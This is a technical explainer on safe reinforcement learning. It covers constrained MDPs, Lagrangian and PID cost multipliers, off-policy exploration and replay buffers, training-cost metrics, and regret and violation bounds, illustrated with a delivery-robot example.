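# Exploration and data diversity in safe reinforcement learning

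## Reinforcement learning, replay buffers and cost limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes the outcome and receives a number that scores it. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that earn higher total scores. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and driving software. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that records danger or damage, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict well, therefore affects safety as well as learning.

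For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels across a campus in runs of 400 time steps. It earns a reward of 1 for each metre of progress towards its destination. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone, a service lane that lorries use.

### States, returns and critics

At every step, the robot's state consists of its position and speed, the destination, and whatever its sensors detect nearby. The robot chooses an action, here a direction and a speed, and the state changes. A transition records the state, action, reward, cost and next state for one step. The robot's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability.

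The robot is trained to get a high return, which is the total of all the rewards still to come. Most algorithms discount this total by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.975, three steps that each gain a metre have a return of 1 + 0.975 + 0.951, about 2.93, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for 8% of its original value. Costs add up in the same way.

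The robot cannot observe future totals, so it predicts them with a critic. A critic is a learned function, now usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted total if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy. Off-policy safe methods typically train a reward critic, Q_r, and a cost critic, Q_c, and adjust the policy towards actions with high predicted reward and acceptable predicted cost.

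One way to train the cost critic would be to wait for the end of a run, add up the costs and correct every prediction made along the way. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of their textbook, describe a faster way, which corrects each prediction one step later and uses the next prediction as a stand-in for everything that has not happened yet. Applied to the cost critic, the rule is

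Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is a step size. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the robot stands at the edge of the service lane and its critic predicts a future cost of 2.9 for driving straight on. The robot drives on, enters the lane and pays 1, and from its new position the critic predicts 4.0. The corrected figure is 1 + 0.975 × 4.0 = 4.9, so the error is 2.0. With α = 0.1 the old prediction moves from 2.9 to 3.1. (A neural network does not store predictions one by one, so there the update nudges the network's weights in the direction of 4.9.)

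When the robot later updates its estimate for the position before the edge, the higher value carries back one more step. After enough updates, the critic gives high estimates for positions well before the lane. But the update relies on the critic's own estimate. If 4.0 was too low, the new prediction is too low as well, and the error can't be detected from this transition alone.

### Learning from one policy while following another

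The robot must sometimes take actions that it does not currently rate best, or it would never find out if they are better. Sutton and Barto distinguish two ways of combining this exploration with learning. An on-policy method evaluates and improves the same policy that chooses the robot's actions, including the exploratory ones. An off-policy method uses two policies. The robot learns the target policy and will use it once deployed, while the exploration policy (the textbook's "behavior policy") chooses the actions during data collection.

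Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows how off-policy and on-policy learning differ. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. It loses 1 point per step, and stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. Sutton and Barto ran two algorithms on this grid, both of which took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning, which is off-policy, learned the values of the best path, which runs right along the edge. Sarsa, which is on-policy, accounted for its own random moves in its predictions and learned a longer path away from the edge. Although Q-learning found the better path, it scored worse during training because its random moves kept taking it off the cliff. If the share of random moves gradually fell to zero, both algorithms would end up on the shortest path.

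Suppose the delivery robot drives for ten steps along the edge of the service lane. It has four possible moves and picks one at random on 10% of steps, so at each step it has a 2.5% chance of swerving into the lane. About 22% of its runs therefore enter the lane, even though the target policy never does. The training cost, measured during data collection, is above zero, but the test cost is zero because the learned policy is evaluated without the random moves.

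An on-policy method gathers data with the same policy that is tested, so its training cost and test cost are the same. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) attribute the dominance of on-policy methods in safe reinforcement learning partly to the fact that each update enforcing the cost limit acts directly on the policy that gathers the data. The cost can still be high, since an on-policy robot in its first hours can stray into the lane as often as any other.

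### The replay buffer

Off-policy learning is attractive because it can use the same experience many times. An on-policy learner has to discard its transitions soon after its policy changes, because they come from a policy it no longer follows. An off-policy learner can keep them in a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which it draws random batches for training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the replay buffer to Lin's 1992 work.

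Consecutive steps of a run look almost alike, and training a neural network on them in order can be inefficient and unstable. Drawing random batches from the buffer helps because each batch mixes many places and times. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds that the buffer's contents change slowly, which steadies learning further. A buffer also lets a learner use a rare experience for more than one update, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) noted. If the robot spends one step in two hundred in the service lane, those few steps are nearly all the evidence its cost critic has about danger, so discarding them after one update would be wasteful.

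Each transition can be reused many times. In their navigation experiments, Li and colleagues stored up to a million transitions and drew a batch of 256 after each step, so a transition entered about 256 batches on average. The extra uses add no risk because the robot does not have to drive.

Driving simulations by Li and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. After 512,000 steps of training at an intersection without traffic lights, CPPOPID, an on-policy method, collided in 183 of 2,000 test runs, while SACLag, an off-policy method, collided in 33. SACLag also had fewer collisions and off-road events during training, 1,755 compared with 4,969. Each method was trained only once on this task, and the two algorithms differ in more than their use of data, so the exact gap deserves little weight. The results do show that an off-policy learner does not necessarily do more damage during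 training, even when its exploration policy takes risks that its target policy would not.

Old data can also mislead, because it may come from a policy quite unlike the current one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that, with neural networks, learning from such data is not guaranteed to be harmless. Some samplers therefore favour recent transitions. But a sampler can only draw transitions that took place, so the variety of the data added to the buffer matters a great deal.

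### Writing down the limit

The standard formulation of a cost limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit it to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, and *SGPC* (2026), a recent off-policy method, still starts from it. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP consists of the states, the actions, those chances, a reward function, a cost function, the discount factor and a cost limit d. The problem is to choose the policy π that will

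maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the runs that π might produce. In words, the agent should earn the highest expected return among the policies whose expected total cost is at most d.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the operator allows the robot an average of 10 hazard steps per run. A shortcut down the service lane gains 300 metres in the time available but takes 40 steps in the hazard zone. A detour gains 200 metres and avoids the zone. Always taking the shortcut would break the limit, and always taking the detour would leave the allowance unused. The best policy is to take the shortcut at random on one run in four, for an expected cost of 10 hazard steps and an expected gain of 225 metres. More generally, Altman proved that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise.

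The operator could instead subtract the cost from the reward, as a penalty of some number of metres for each hazard step. In this example, the best policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 2.5 metres per step and always takes the detour if it is above 2.5, so no fixed penalty makes the one-in-four policy the only best choice. Kushwaha and colleagues note more generally that a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent respects the limit. Many CMDP algorithms use such a penalty internally, but they adjust its weight, the Lagrange multiplier, during learning.

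Discounting brings a practical trap. People state limits per run, while the cost critic predicts a discounted total, which is much smaller. Li and colleagues convert one into the other with

d = d_run × (1 − γᵀ) / (T (1 − γ))

where T is the length of a run. For T = 400, γ = 0.975 and a limit of 10 per run, d comes to about 1.0. The reasoning is simple enough: 10 hazard steps in 400 is 0.025 per step, and with this γ the critic in effect looks about 40 steps ahead. An engineer who compared the critic's output directly with 10 would permit roughly ten times the intended cost.

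The conversion assumes that cost is spread evenly over the run, which may not be true. Discounted from the start of a run, 40 hazard steps total about 25 if they come at the very beginning and nearly zero if they come at the very end. Li and colleagues apply the limit to the average prediction over all the states the policy visits, so timing matters less than it would if they checked only the starting state.

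### Soft and hard constraints

The robot that takes the shortcut on a quarter of its runs spends 40 steps among the lorries on each of those runs, but still obeys its limit of 10. A CMDP limit permits this because it is a soft constraint. Soft constraints apply through a penalty or on average, so single actions and episodes (runs) can exceed them. A hard constraint must hold at every step or in every episode, though possibly only with high probability.

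*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer scale with three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the system only encourages. The lowest level includes penalties and limits on expected total cost. The top level is hard in the sense above, and so is the middle level when the stated probability is high. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, from the CMDP's limit on expected total cost to a threshold that the cost must stay under at every step with probability 1.

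For the robot, a hard constraint might be "never enter the service lane" or "no run with more than 10 hazard steps". Either one rules out the shortcut, leaving only the detour, and the robot loses an average of 25 metres per run. The operator has to decide whether the lane is only a nuisance, so that a limit on the average is enough, or whether even one collision there is too many. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) points out that an agent reaches an unsafe state at a particular moment, while a CMDP constraint limits only the expected cumulative cost of a whole trajectory.

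Terminology varies. Kushwaha and colleagues at one point describe the costs in a CMDP as hard constraints too, meaning that the limit is separate from the reward, so no amount of extra reward can make up for exceeding it. They do not mean that every run stays under the limit.

### What the critic does not know

To respect any limit while it is still learning, the robot has to judge an action before taking it. Without a reliable map or model, it relies mostly on its cost critic to do this. How far it can trust the critic depends on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Each visit to a new street reduces the robot's epistemic uncertainty about it, but chance events, such as a lorry turning into the lane at a given moment, may stay unpredictable however long the robot drives there.

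A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several critics and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose five cost critics predict 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 for a familiar turn, and 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 for a turn into an alley that is missing from the buffer. Both sets average 3.0, but the standard deviation is about 0.14 for the first and 2.4 for the second. Li and colleagues also compute the spread of five cost critics' predictions, and they name its reliability as the main limitation of their method, because the critics learn from a shared pool of predictions and can come to agree even about situations that the data hardly cover. Agreement among critics is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar action is safe.

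Trying the alley would settle the matter, and learning theory gives a reason to try it. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if it keeps updating every combination of state and action, and Sutton and Barto note that any method with such a guarantee in the general case needs the same. For the robot, those combinations include driving into the service lane. The learner needs varied experience to tell good actions from bad ones, including some experience that the cost limit is meant to prevent.

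## How soft costs let exploration take unsafe actions

The usual way to train an agent under a CMDP limit is to subtract λ units of reward for each unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, until the agent's average cost settles at the limit. While λ is still too low, unsafe actions yield a net gain in reward, so the agent takes them.

### The Lagrangian method

Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them into one quantity:

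L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The method looks for the policy with the highest L, assuming λ always takes the value that makes L lowest. If a policy's cost is above d, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so that policy is not chosen. If the cost is below d, the bracket is negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit, which is the solution to the CMDP.

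No program can try every λ for every policy, so in practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy a little for the current λ, then measures the cost and updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while cost exceeds d and falls while cost is below d. Researchers also call this a primal-dual method because it updates the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) in turn.

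An adjustable penalty is much more reliable than a fixed one at keeping a policy under the safety limit, at least once training is over. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared the two on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Both versions used PPO, an on-policy algorithm. With a fixed penalty, the final policy stayed under the limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but in only two at the hardest. With a penalty adjusted by a Lagrange multiplier, it did so in seven tasks at the easiest level and in all eight at the two harder ones.

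### How long the penalty takes to work

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action with reward 1 and cost 0 and a risky action with reward 3 and cost 1. An episode lasts 100 steps, the limit d is 10, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.001. Without discounting, the risky action is worth 3 − λ and the safe one 1, so the agent prefers the risky action until λ passes 2.

In the first episode the agent takes the risky action 100 times. Its cost is 90 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.09. The risky action is now worth 2.91, still nearly three times as much as the safe one, so the agent keeps taking it in the second episode. It switches to the safe action only after episode 23, when λ rises from 1.98 to 2.07. By then it has accumulated 2,300 units of cost, where the limit allowed 230.

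Starting λ at 2 would avoid the delay, but the right value depends on how much reward the agent must give up to avoid a unit of cost, which the agent has not yet learned. The right value also depends on the units of reward. If both rewards were ten times larger, the agent would not switch until λ passed 20, after 223 episodes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports this sensitivity in simulated robots and largely removes it by rescaling the cost term so that reward and cost have equal influence on the policy when λ is 1.

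A larger step size would also help. With η = 0.01, the agent in the example would switch after three episodes. But a neural-network policy needs many updates to change its behaviour, and a multiplier that changes too fast swings between extremes. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method rely on updating λ more slowly than the policy, so the agent may exceed the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

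The switch to safe actions after episode 23 is temporary. Each safe episode is 10 under the limit, which lowers λ by 0.01, and after about eight of them the risky action scores higher again. One risky episode then raises λ by 0.09, enough for nine more safe episodes. From then on, the agent takes only risky actions in one episode out of ten.

Real agents change more gradually, but they oscillate too. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling. The multiplier therefore peaks just as cost falls to the limit, pushes cost well below it, and then declines until cost rises above the limit again. Stooke and colleagues observed such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments they used with the plain Lagrangian method.

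### Faster multipliers

Engineers know this pattern from thermostats and cruise control. The plain update is what they call integral control, because λ is proportional to the accumulated excess. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess, J_c − d. I is the running sum of excesses, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The engineer chooses the three K's, and with K_P = K_D = 0 the rule reduces to the plain Lagrangian method.

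If K_I is still 0.001, K_P is 0.02 and K_D is 0.01, then after the first risky episode the proportional term is 1.8, the integral term is 0.09 and the derivative term is 1.0 (counting the previous cost as zero). They add up to λ = 2.89, so the agent switches after one episode instead of 23.

Under PID control, the agent also switches straight back. After one safe episode, the excess is −10, the derivative term is zero and λ drops to zero. When cost is exactly at the limit, only the integral term can hold λ at 2. With K_I = 0.001, that takes 2,000 units of accumulated excess, close to the 23 × 90 = 2,070 that the plain method accumulated. In this example, PID control reacts at once but does not avoid the accumulated excess, because the agent has only two modes and jumps between them. PID control has an advantage when the policy changes gradually, because the extra terms damp the oscillation.

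Experiments support this. In four Safety Gym environments, Stooke and colleagues found that adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training for every K_I below about 0.1. On the task they examined most closely, in which a four-legged robot walks to a series of goals, returns also stayed high over most of that range. In another task, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. Tomilin and colleagues later found that PID control exceeded the limit by less than the plain multiplier on every easiest-level task where either one exceeded it. Across all three levels, however, the plain multiplier ended up under the limit in 96% of cases and PID control in 79%. An engineer who compared only the final policies would therefore choose the plain multiplier, even though it exceeded the limit by more during training on those easiest-level tasks.

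Newer controllers reduce violations further. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances as they occur and compensates for them. In a task where a simulated car presses buttons, the violation rate during training was about 90% with the plain multiplier, 85% with PID and 50% with ADRC. In a task where the car drives in circles, the rates were 47%, 53% and 21%, so PID does not always reduce violations. The rates also varied widely between runs.

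Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the amount by which cost exceeds its limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the algorithm CAL and shows that it amounts to replacing the multiplier λ with λ + c (J_c − d), where c is a constant, J_c is a cautious estimate of cost and d is the limit. The penalty therefore rises as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, much as it does with a proportional term. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the multiplier oscillated less with the augmented Lagrangian than with the standard one, and that the policy reached the safety threshold significantly faster.

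All these controllers adjust the penalty according to a measured or predicted cost, but an agent that has never encountered a hazard has no cost to measure. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, criticise penalties that depend only on the cost accumulated so far, because they ignore violations that are about to happen. Their method adds the cost critic's forecast to the cost already incurred in the episode, and multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the total. In their illustration, with a limit of 25, the weight is 0.89 at a total of 23, zero at 25 and −8 at 27. This can discourage an action before the episode reaches its cost limit, but only if the critic has learned to predict the cost, and early in training it has hardly any data to learn from.

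### Bad episodes behind a good average

Once the two-action agent has settled into its cycle, one episode in ten has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero. The agent stays within its limit only on average, like the delivery robot that takes the shortcut on one run in four.

A multiplier can lower the average cost of training episodes while making the worst ones more costly. *Saute RL* (2022) gives figures for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals. With a PID-controlled multiplier, the average episode cost was 13.7, about a third less than the 19.9 for an agent trained without any limit. One in ten episodes cost 48 or more, compared with 52 without a limit, but one in a hundred cost 83 or more, compared with 68.

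*Saute RL* adds the remaining cost allowance to the state, so that the agent can act differently when little is left. On the same task, it brought the average down to 0.2 and the 99% figure to zero, with only a slightly lower return. It did less well in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, where a PPO version of the method stayed under the limit, on average, in just three of the eight tasks at the easiest level and one at the hardest.

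### When another policy collects the data

Off-policy learning also poses a problem because the limit usually applies to the target policy, while the exploration policy chooses the actions. Suppose the two-action agent's target policy takes the risky action on 10 steps out of 100, so its expected cost of 10 is at the limit. To gather varied data, the exploration policy replaces 20% of the actions with a random choice between the two. The other 80 steps contribute 8 units of expected cost and the 20 random ones contribute 10, for a training cost of 18.

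If the algorithm updates λ from the critic's prediction for the target policy, λ doesn't change, because that prediction equals the limit of 10. The agent can then exceed the limit by 80% throughout training without any increase in the penalty. Updating λ from the measured training cost would raise λ, but λ affects only the target policy. Since the random actions alone incur a cost of 10, the target policy would have to stop taking risky actions altogether to meet the limit.

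The critic's prediction may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that λ moves in the wrong direction when an error puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. For example, if the true cost is 11, above the limit, and the critic predicts 9, below it, the penalty falls when it should rise. Off-policy cost critics tend to err in this direction, underestimating the true cost.

In driving experiments by Li and colleagues, CAL and a version of ORAC had similar collision rates in testing but very different safety records in training. ORAC explores by favouring actions that might bring high reward and low cost. At the intersection without traffic lights, it collided in 18 of 2,000 test runs and CAL in 23. While collecting training data, however, ORAC caused 3,589 collisions and off-road events and CAL caused 739. The method Li and colleagues propose, which also bounds the cost of exploration,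 caused 1,123 during training and collided in 12 test runs. These figures come from a single training run per algorithm, but ORAC also caused more collisions and off-road events than CAL in the other two traffic scenarios, about twice as many.

### On-policy methods also exceed the limit

On-policy methods avoid this mismatch, but the policy may still far exceed the cost limit while it learns. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained on-policy methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit. All four satisfied the cost limit at the end, but three exceeded it during training. For one of the three, P3O, the average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

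In two other tasks, pushing a block and driving in circles, every method noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. An on-policy agent may have to discover this repeatedly. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that model-free agents without a replay buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

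Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an on-policy method from 2017, tries to avoid the delay by calculating a new permissible update each time. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, CPO estimates how a small change in the policy would alter the cost, and looks for the change that adds the most reward while keeping the estimated cost under d. If the estimate is wrong, the actual cost can exceed d. When Ray and colleagues tried CPO on 18 environments, it failed to meet the limit in nearly all of them, which they attributed to approximation errors. Its final policies exceeded the limit by 59% as much as those of an agent with no limit, compared with about 2% to 3% for two Lagrangian methods. The Lagrangian agents, however, earned less than half of CPO's return. These figures are rough, because Ray and colleagues ran each experiment three times with hand-tuned settings.

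### Measuring what happens during training

Ray and colleagues ran those tests in Safety Gym, which they built for such comparisons. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes it as a suite for measuring progress towards agents that "respect safety constraints while training". A simulated robot (a point, a car or a four-legged walker) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects surround it, and the layout changes every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. The tests used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25.

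*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed with a unified benchmark, which Tomilin and colleagues call the most widely used for safe continuous control. CRAX runs this kind of test on graphics processors and, at its peak, completes 25 to 180 times as many steps per second. The speed allows more repetitions, which matter because chance strongly affects the results. On CRAX's easiest level, the margin of error around the final scores averaged about 40% with three training runs and 22% with five.

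Results for any off-policy agent should include training cost and test cost separately, because an agent with a low test cost may have had many accidents during training. The training cost has to come from the agent's actual experience, including exploratory actions, and not from separate evaluation runs.

The cost rate is a simple summary of cost during training. Ray and colleagues define it as the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, an agent that met the limit on average throughout training would have a cost rate of at most 0.025. The cost rate counts all harm, whereas measures such as cumulative violation add up only the excess over the limit.

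The cost rate has two weaknesses, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge. First, a long run can dilute high early costs. The two-action agent has a target of 10/100 = 0.1, and its cost rate falls from 1.0 after 23 episodes to 0.12 after 1,000 and 0.102 after 10,000, even though the total still includes the 2,300 units from the start. Second, an oscillating run can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Plotting the cost of each episode reveals both problems, and reporting the worst episode, or the 99% figure as in *Saute RL*, shows how bad the peaks were.

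Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) measures how violations were spaced within episodes, which even per-episode costs don't show. It is the length of the longest unbroken run of steps that incurred a cost in each episode, averaged over all episodes. The table compares three agents, each with a total cost of 100 over ten episodes of 100 steps.

| Agent | When it incurs cost | Cost rate | Worst episode | EMCC |
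|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten isolated steps in every episode | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | One stretch of ten steps in every episode | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | All 100 steps of one episode, none in the others | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

Agent A occasionally clips the edge of a hazard and leaves immediately, while agent C has one long violation that lasts until the episode ends. Both have the same total cost and cost rate, but EMCC distinguishes them. EMCC does not distinguish B from C, because averaging over episodes can hide a rare, severe violation. The worst episode is therefore needed as well.

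A higher EMCC is not always worse. If each contact breaks a vase, ten separate contacts do more harm than one long one, but ten consecutive steps of heat may burn out a motor that would survive ten brief exposures. EMCC also does not measure the size of each cost, and a single safe step in the middle of a long violation cuts the count in half.

### When a soft limit is reasonable

A soft limit suits harms that add up and can offset one another. Stooke and colleagues give the example of wear and tear on a robot. If a joint wears a little faster this week and a little slower next week, the repair bill is about the same. Energy use is similar, as long as no single peak trips a breaker. Wu and colleagues tested CAL on a real advertising task, automatic bidding for advertising space. An advertiser who cares about average spending can make up for overspending one day by spending less the next.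 Enforcing a strict cap on the account would need a separate rule that stops the bidding.

A soft limit is a poor choice when one violation can do lasting harm, because acting safely afterwards does not undo it. Tomilin and colleagues contrast driving, where unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety impossible, with controlling a nuclear reactor, which leaves no margin for error. Even in driving, a limit on the average over many runs is poorly suited to preventing collisions with pedestrians, because it can allow some to happen while the car learns.

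Tightening a soft limit does not make it a hard one. If the two-action agent's limit were zero instead of 10, λ would rise by 0.1 per episode and pass 2 after 21 episodes. The agent would then stay with the safe action, since λ could no longer fall, but it would already have incurred a cost of 2,100, compared with 2,300 under the original limit. Li and colleagues set a limit of just 0.01 in their driving experiments, where one collision cost 10, and every algorithm still caused at least 739 unsafe events in each scenario during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against confusing a Lagrangian penalty with a hard safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out, and adds that physical systems often still need safeguards during training and after deployment.

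## Deciding which safety guarantee to ask for

Adjusting the penalty cannot reveal a danger that the agent has no data on. Suppose the delivery robot's detour passes two alleys that it has never entered and that look identical to its sensors. One would shorten each run by 30 metres without taking the robot among lorries. The other leads into a loading yard, where the robot would spend 40 steps among lorries, four times its allowance of 10. If the robot never enters either alley, it travels an extra 30 metres on every run, or 30 kilometres over a thousand runs. If it tries one, it has an even chance of ending up in the yard.

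More computation does not help, because the robot's data fit both possibilities equally well. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without further information, an agent in an unknown CMDP must try an action at least once to know that it is unsafe. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can reliably stay within the limit throughout and also stop losing reward, even in problems with a single state.

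Guaranteeing zero violations during learning therefore requires prior knowledge, usually a policy whose cost is already known to be below the limit. Such policies are often available. Stradi and colleagues mention "do-nothing" policies, and a rule-based driving controller could also serve.

A safe policy leaves room for experiments because the agent can mix it with an untested one. In the first episode of their algorithm S-OPS, Stradi and colleagues assume the worst about the untested policy and follow the safe one with probability

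(L − d) / (L − β)

where L is the largest cost an episode can have, d is the limit and β is the cost of the safe policy. For the robot, L is 400 and d is 10. If the detour costs nothing, the probability is 390/400, so the robot can follow an untested policy on one run in 40. If the detour already costs 6, the figure drops to about one run in 100. As data come in, the worst case becomes less extreme and the untested policy gets a larger share.

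"Zero violation" here means only that the expected cost of each episode stays within the limit, where the expectation includes the random choice between the two policies. In one run in 40, the robot could still spend all 400 steps among the lorries.

### Regret, violation and cancelled errors

Theorists measure the two kinds of loss separately. Let K be the number of episodes, π_k the policy in episode k and π* the best policy that respects the limit. Then

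regret = Σ [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)]

cumulative violation = Σ [J_c(π_k) − d]

with both sums running over the K episodes. A robot that avoids both alleys forever has a regret proportional to K. A good algorithm has a regret that grows more slowly than K (a "sublinear" regret), so that the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

Most of the bounds are of order √K, ignoring constants and logarithms, because averaging n trials of an action leaves an error of roughly 1/√n in its estimated value. These errors add up to about 19 over 100 trials and about 199 over 10,000, so a hundred times as many trials produce only about ten times the total loss.

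The sums above are flawed because they let an episode under the limit offset an episode over it. In the table, the robot varies its chance of taking the 40-step shortcut down the service lane. As before, the shortcut gains 300 metres and the detour 200, and the best policy within the limit gains 225 metres on average.

| Episode | Chance of shortcut | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Expected gain (m) | Regret (m) |
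|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 18 | +8 | 245 | −20 |
| 2 | 5% | 2 | −8 | 205 | +20 |
| 3 | 40% | 16 | +6 | 240 | −15 |
| 4 | 10% | 4 | −6 | 210 | +15 |
| Signed sum | | | 0 | | 0 |
| Sum of positive terms | | | 14 | | 35 |

This robot scores perfectly on the signed sums, which Müller and colleagues call weak regret, even though it broke the limit in half its episodes. Strong regret counts only the positive terms, so a cautious episode cannot offset a dangerous one. A strong bound also limits how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount. If the strong violation is 1,000 hazard steps, at most 200 episodes can have exceeded the limit by 5 or more steps, whereas a weak violation of 1,000 sets no such maximum.

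Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, could prove only weak bounds for Lagrangian algorithms and left open whether strong ones were possible. Strong bounds are difficult to prove because Lagrangian policies oscillate around the limit, so only their average converges.

Müller and colleagues damped the swings by adding two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update. They tested the method on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward conflicted with safety. The plain Lagrangian algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout the run, while the damped version's oscillations died down. The damped version had lower strong regret but higher weak regret than the plain one.

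Their proven bound is of order K^0.93, which is barely sublinear. Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, then achieved bounds of order √K on both strong regret and strong violation with an efficient algorithm of the same general type. Over a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000 and √K is 1,000.

### Guarantees on the expected cost of an episode

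Efroni and colleagues assume only that some policy meets the limit, and they explore optimistically. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP considers every CMDP that fits the data within statistical error and plays the best policy for the most favourable one. In the alley example, the most favourable CMDP has both alleys safe and quick, so the robot tries them. If it finds the loading yard, the estimated cost rises and the robot stops going there. Strong regret and strong violation are both of order √K. OptCMDP solves a large linear program before every episode, so Lagrangian methods, which need less computation, remained attractive despite their weaker bounds.

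Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, still use optimistic estimates of reward but use pessimistic estimates of cost. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a safe policy of known cost c₀. It plays only that policy until the pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and the limit d (below 8 if c₀ = 6 and d = 10). From then on, it plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d. With high probability (as close to 1 as the engineer chooses), no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and regret is still of order √K.

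The main term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(d − c₀), so halving the safe policy's margin d − c₀ doubles it. For small margins, the bound on the number of opening episodes that use only the safe policy grows as 1/(d − c₀)². Some dependence of this kind on the margin is unavoidable. In their work on hard constraints, Stradi and colleagues construct two problems such that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K on one must have a regret of order √K/ρ on the other, where ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. It can therefore help to look first for a safe policy with a larger margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) bounds the regret of learning such a policy while keeping every episode within the limit.

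Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, can be used when nobody can supply a safe policy, as long as the cost that some safe policy achieves is known. It tightens the limit at first and relaxes it as learning proceeds, which keeps the cumulative violation below a constant however long training lasts. But the cumulative violation is a signed sum, and the proof relies on later episodes under the limit to offset earlier ones over it. The constant therefore does not limit the total excess in the episodes that broke the limit.

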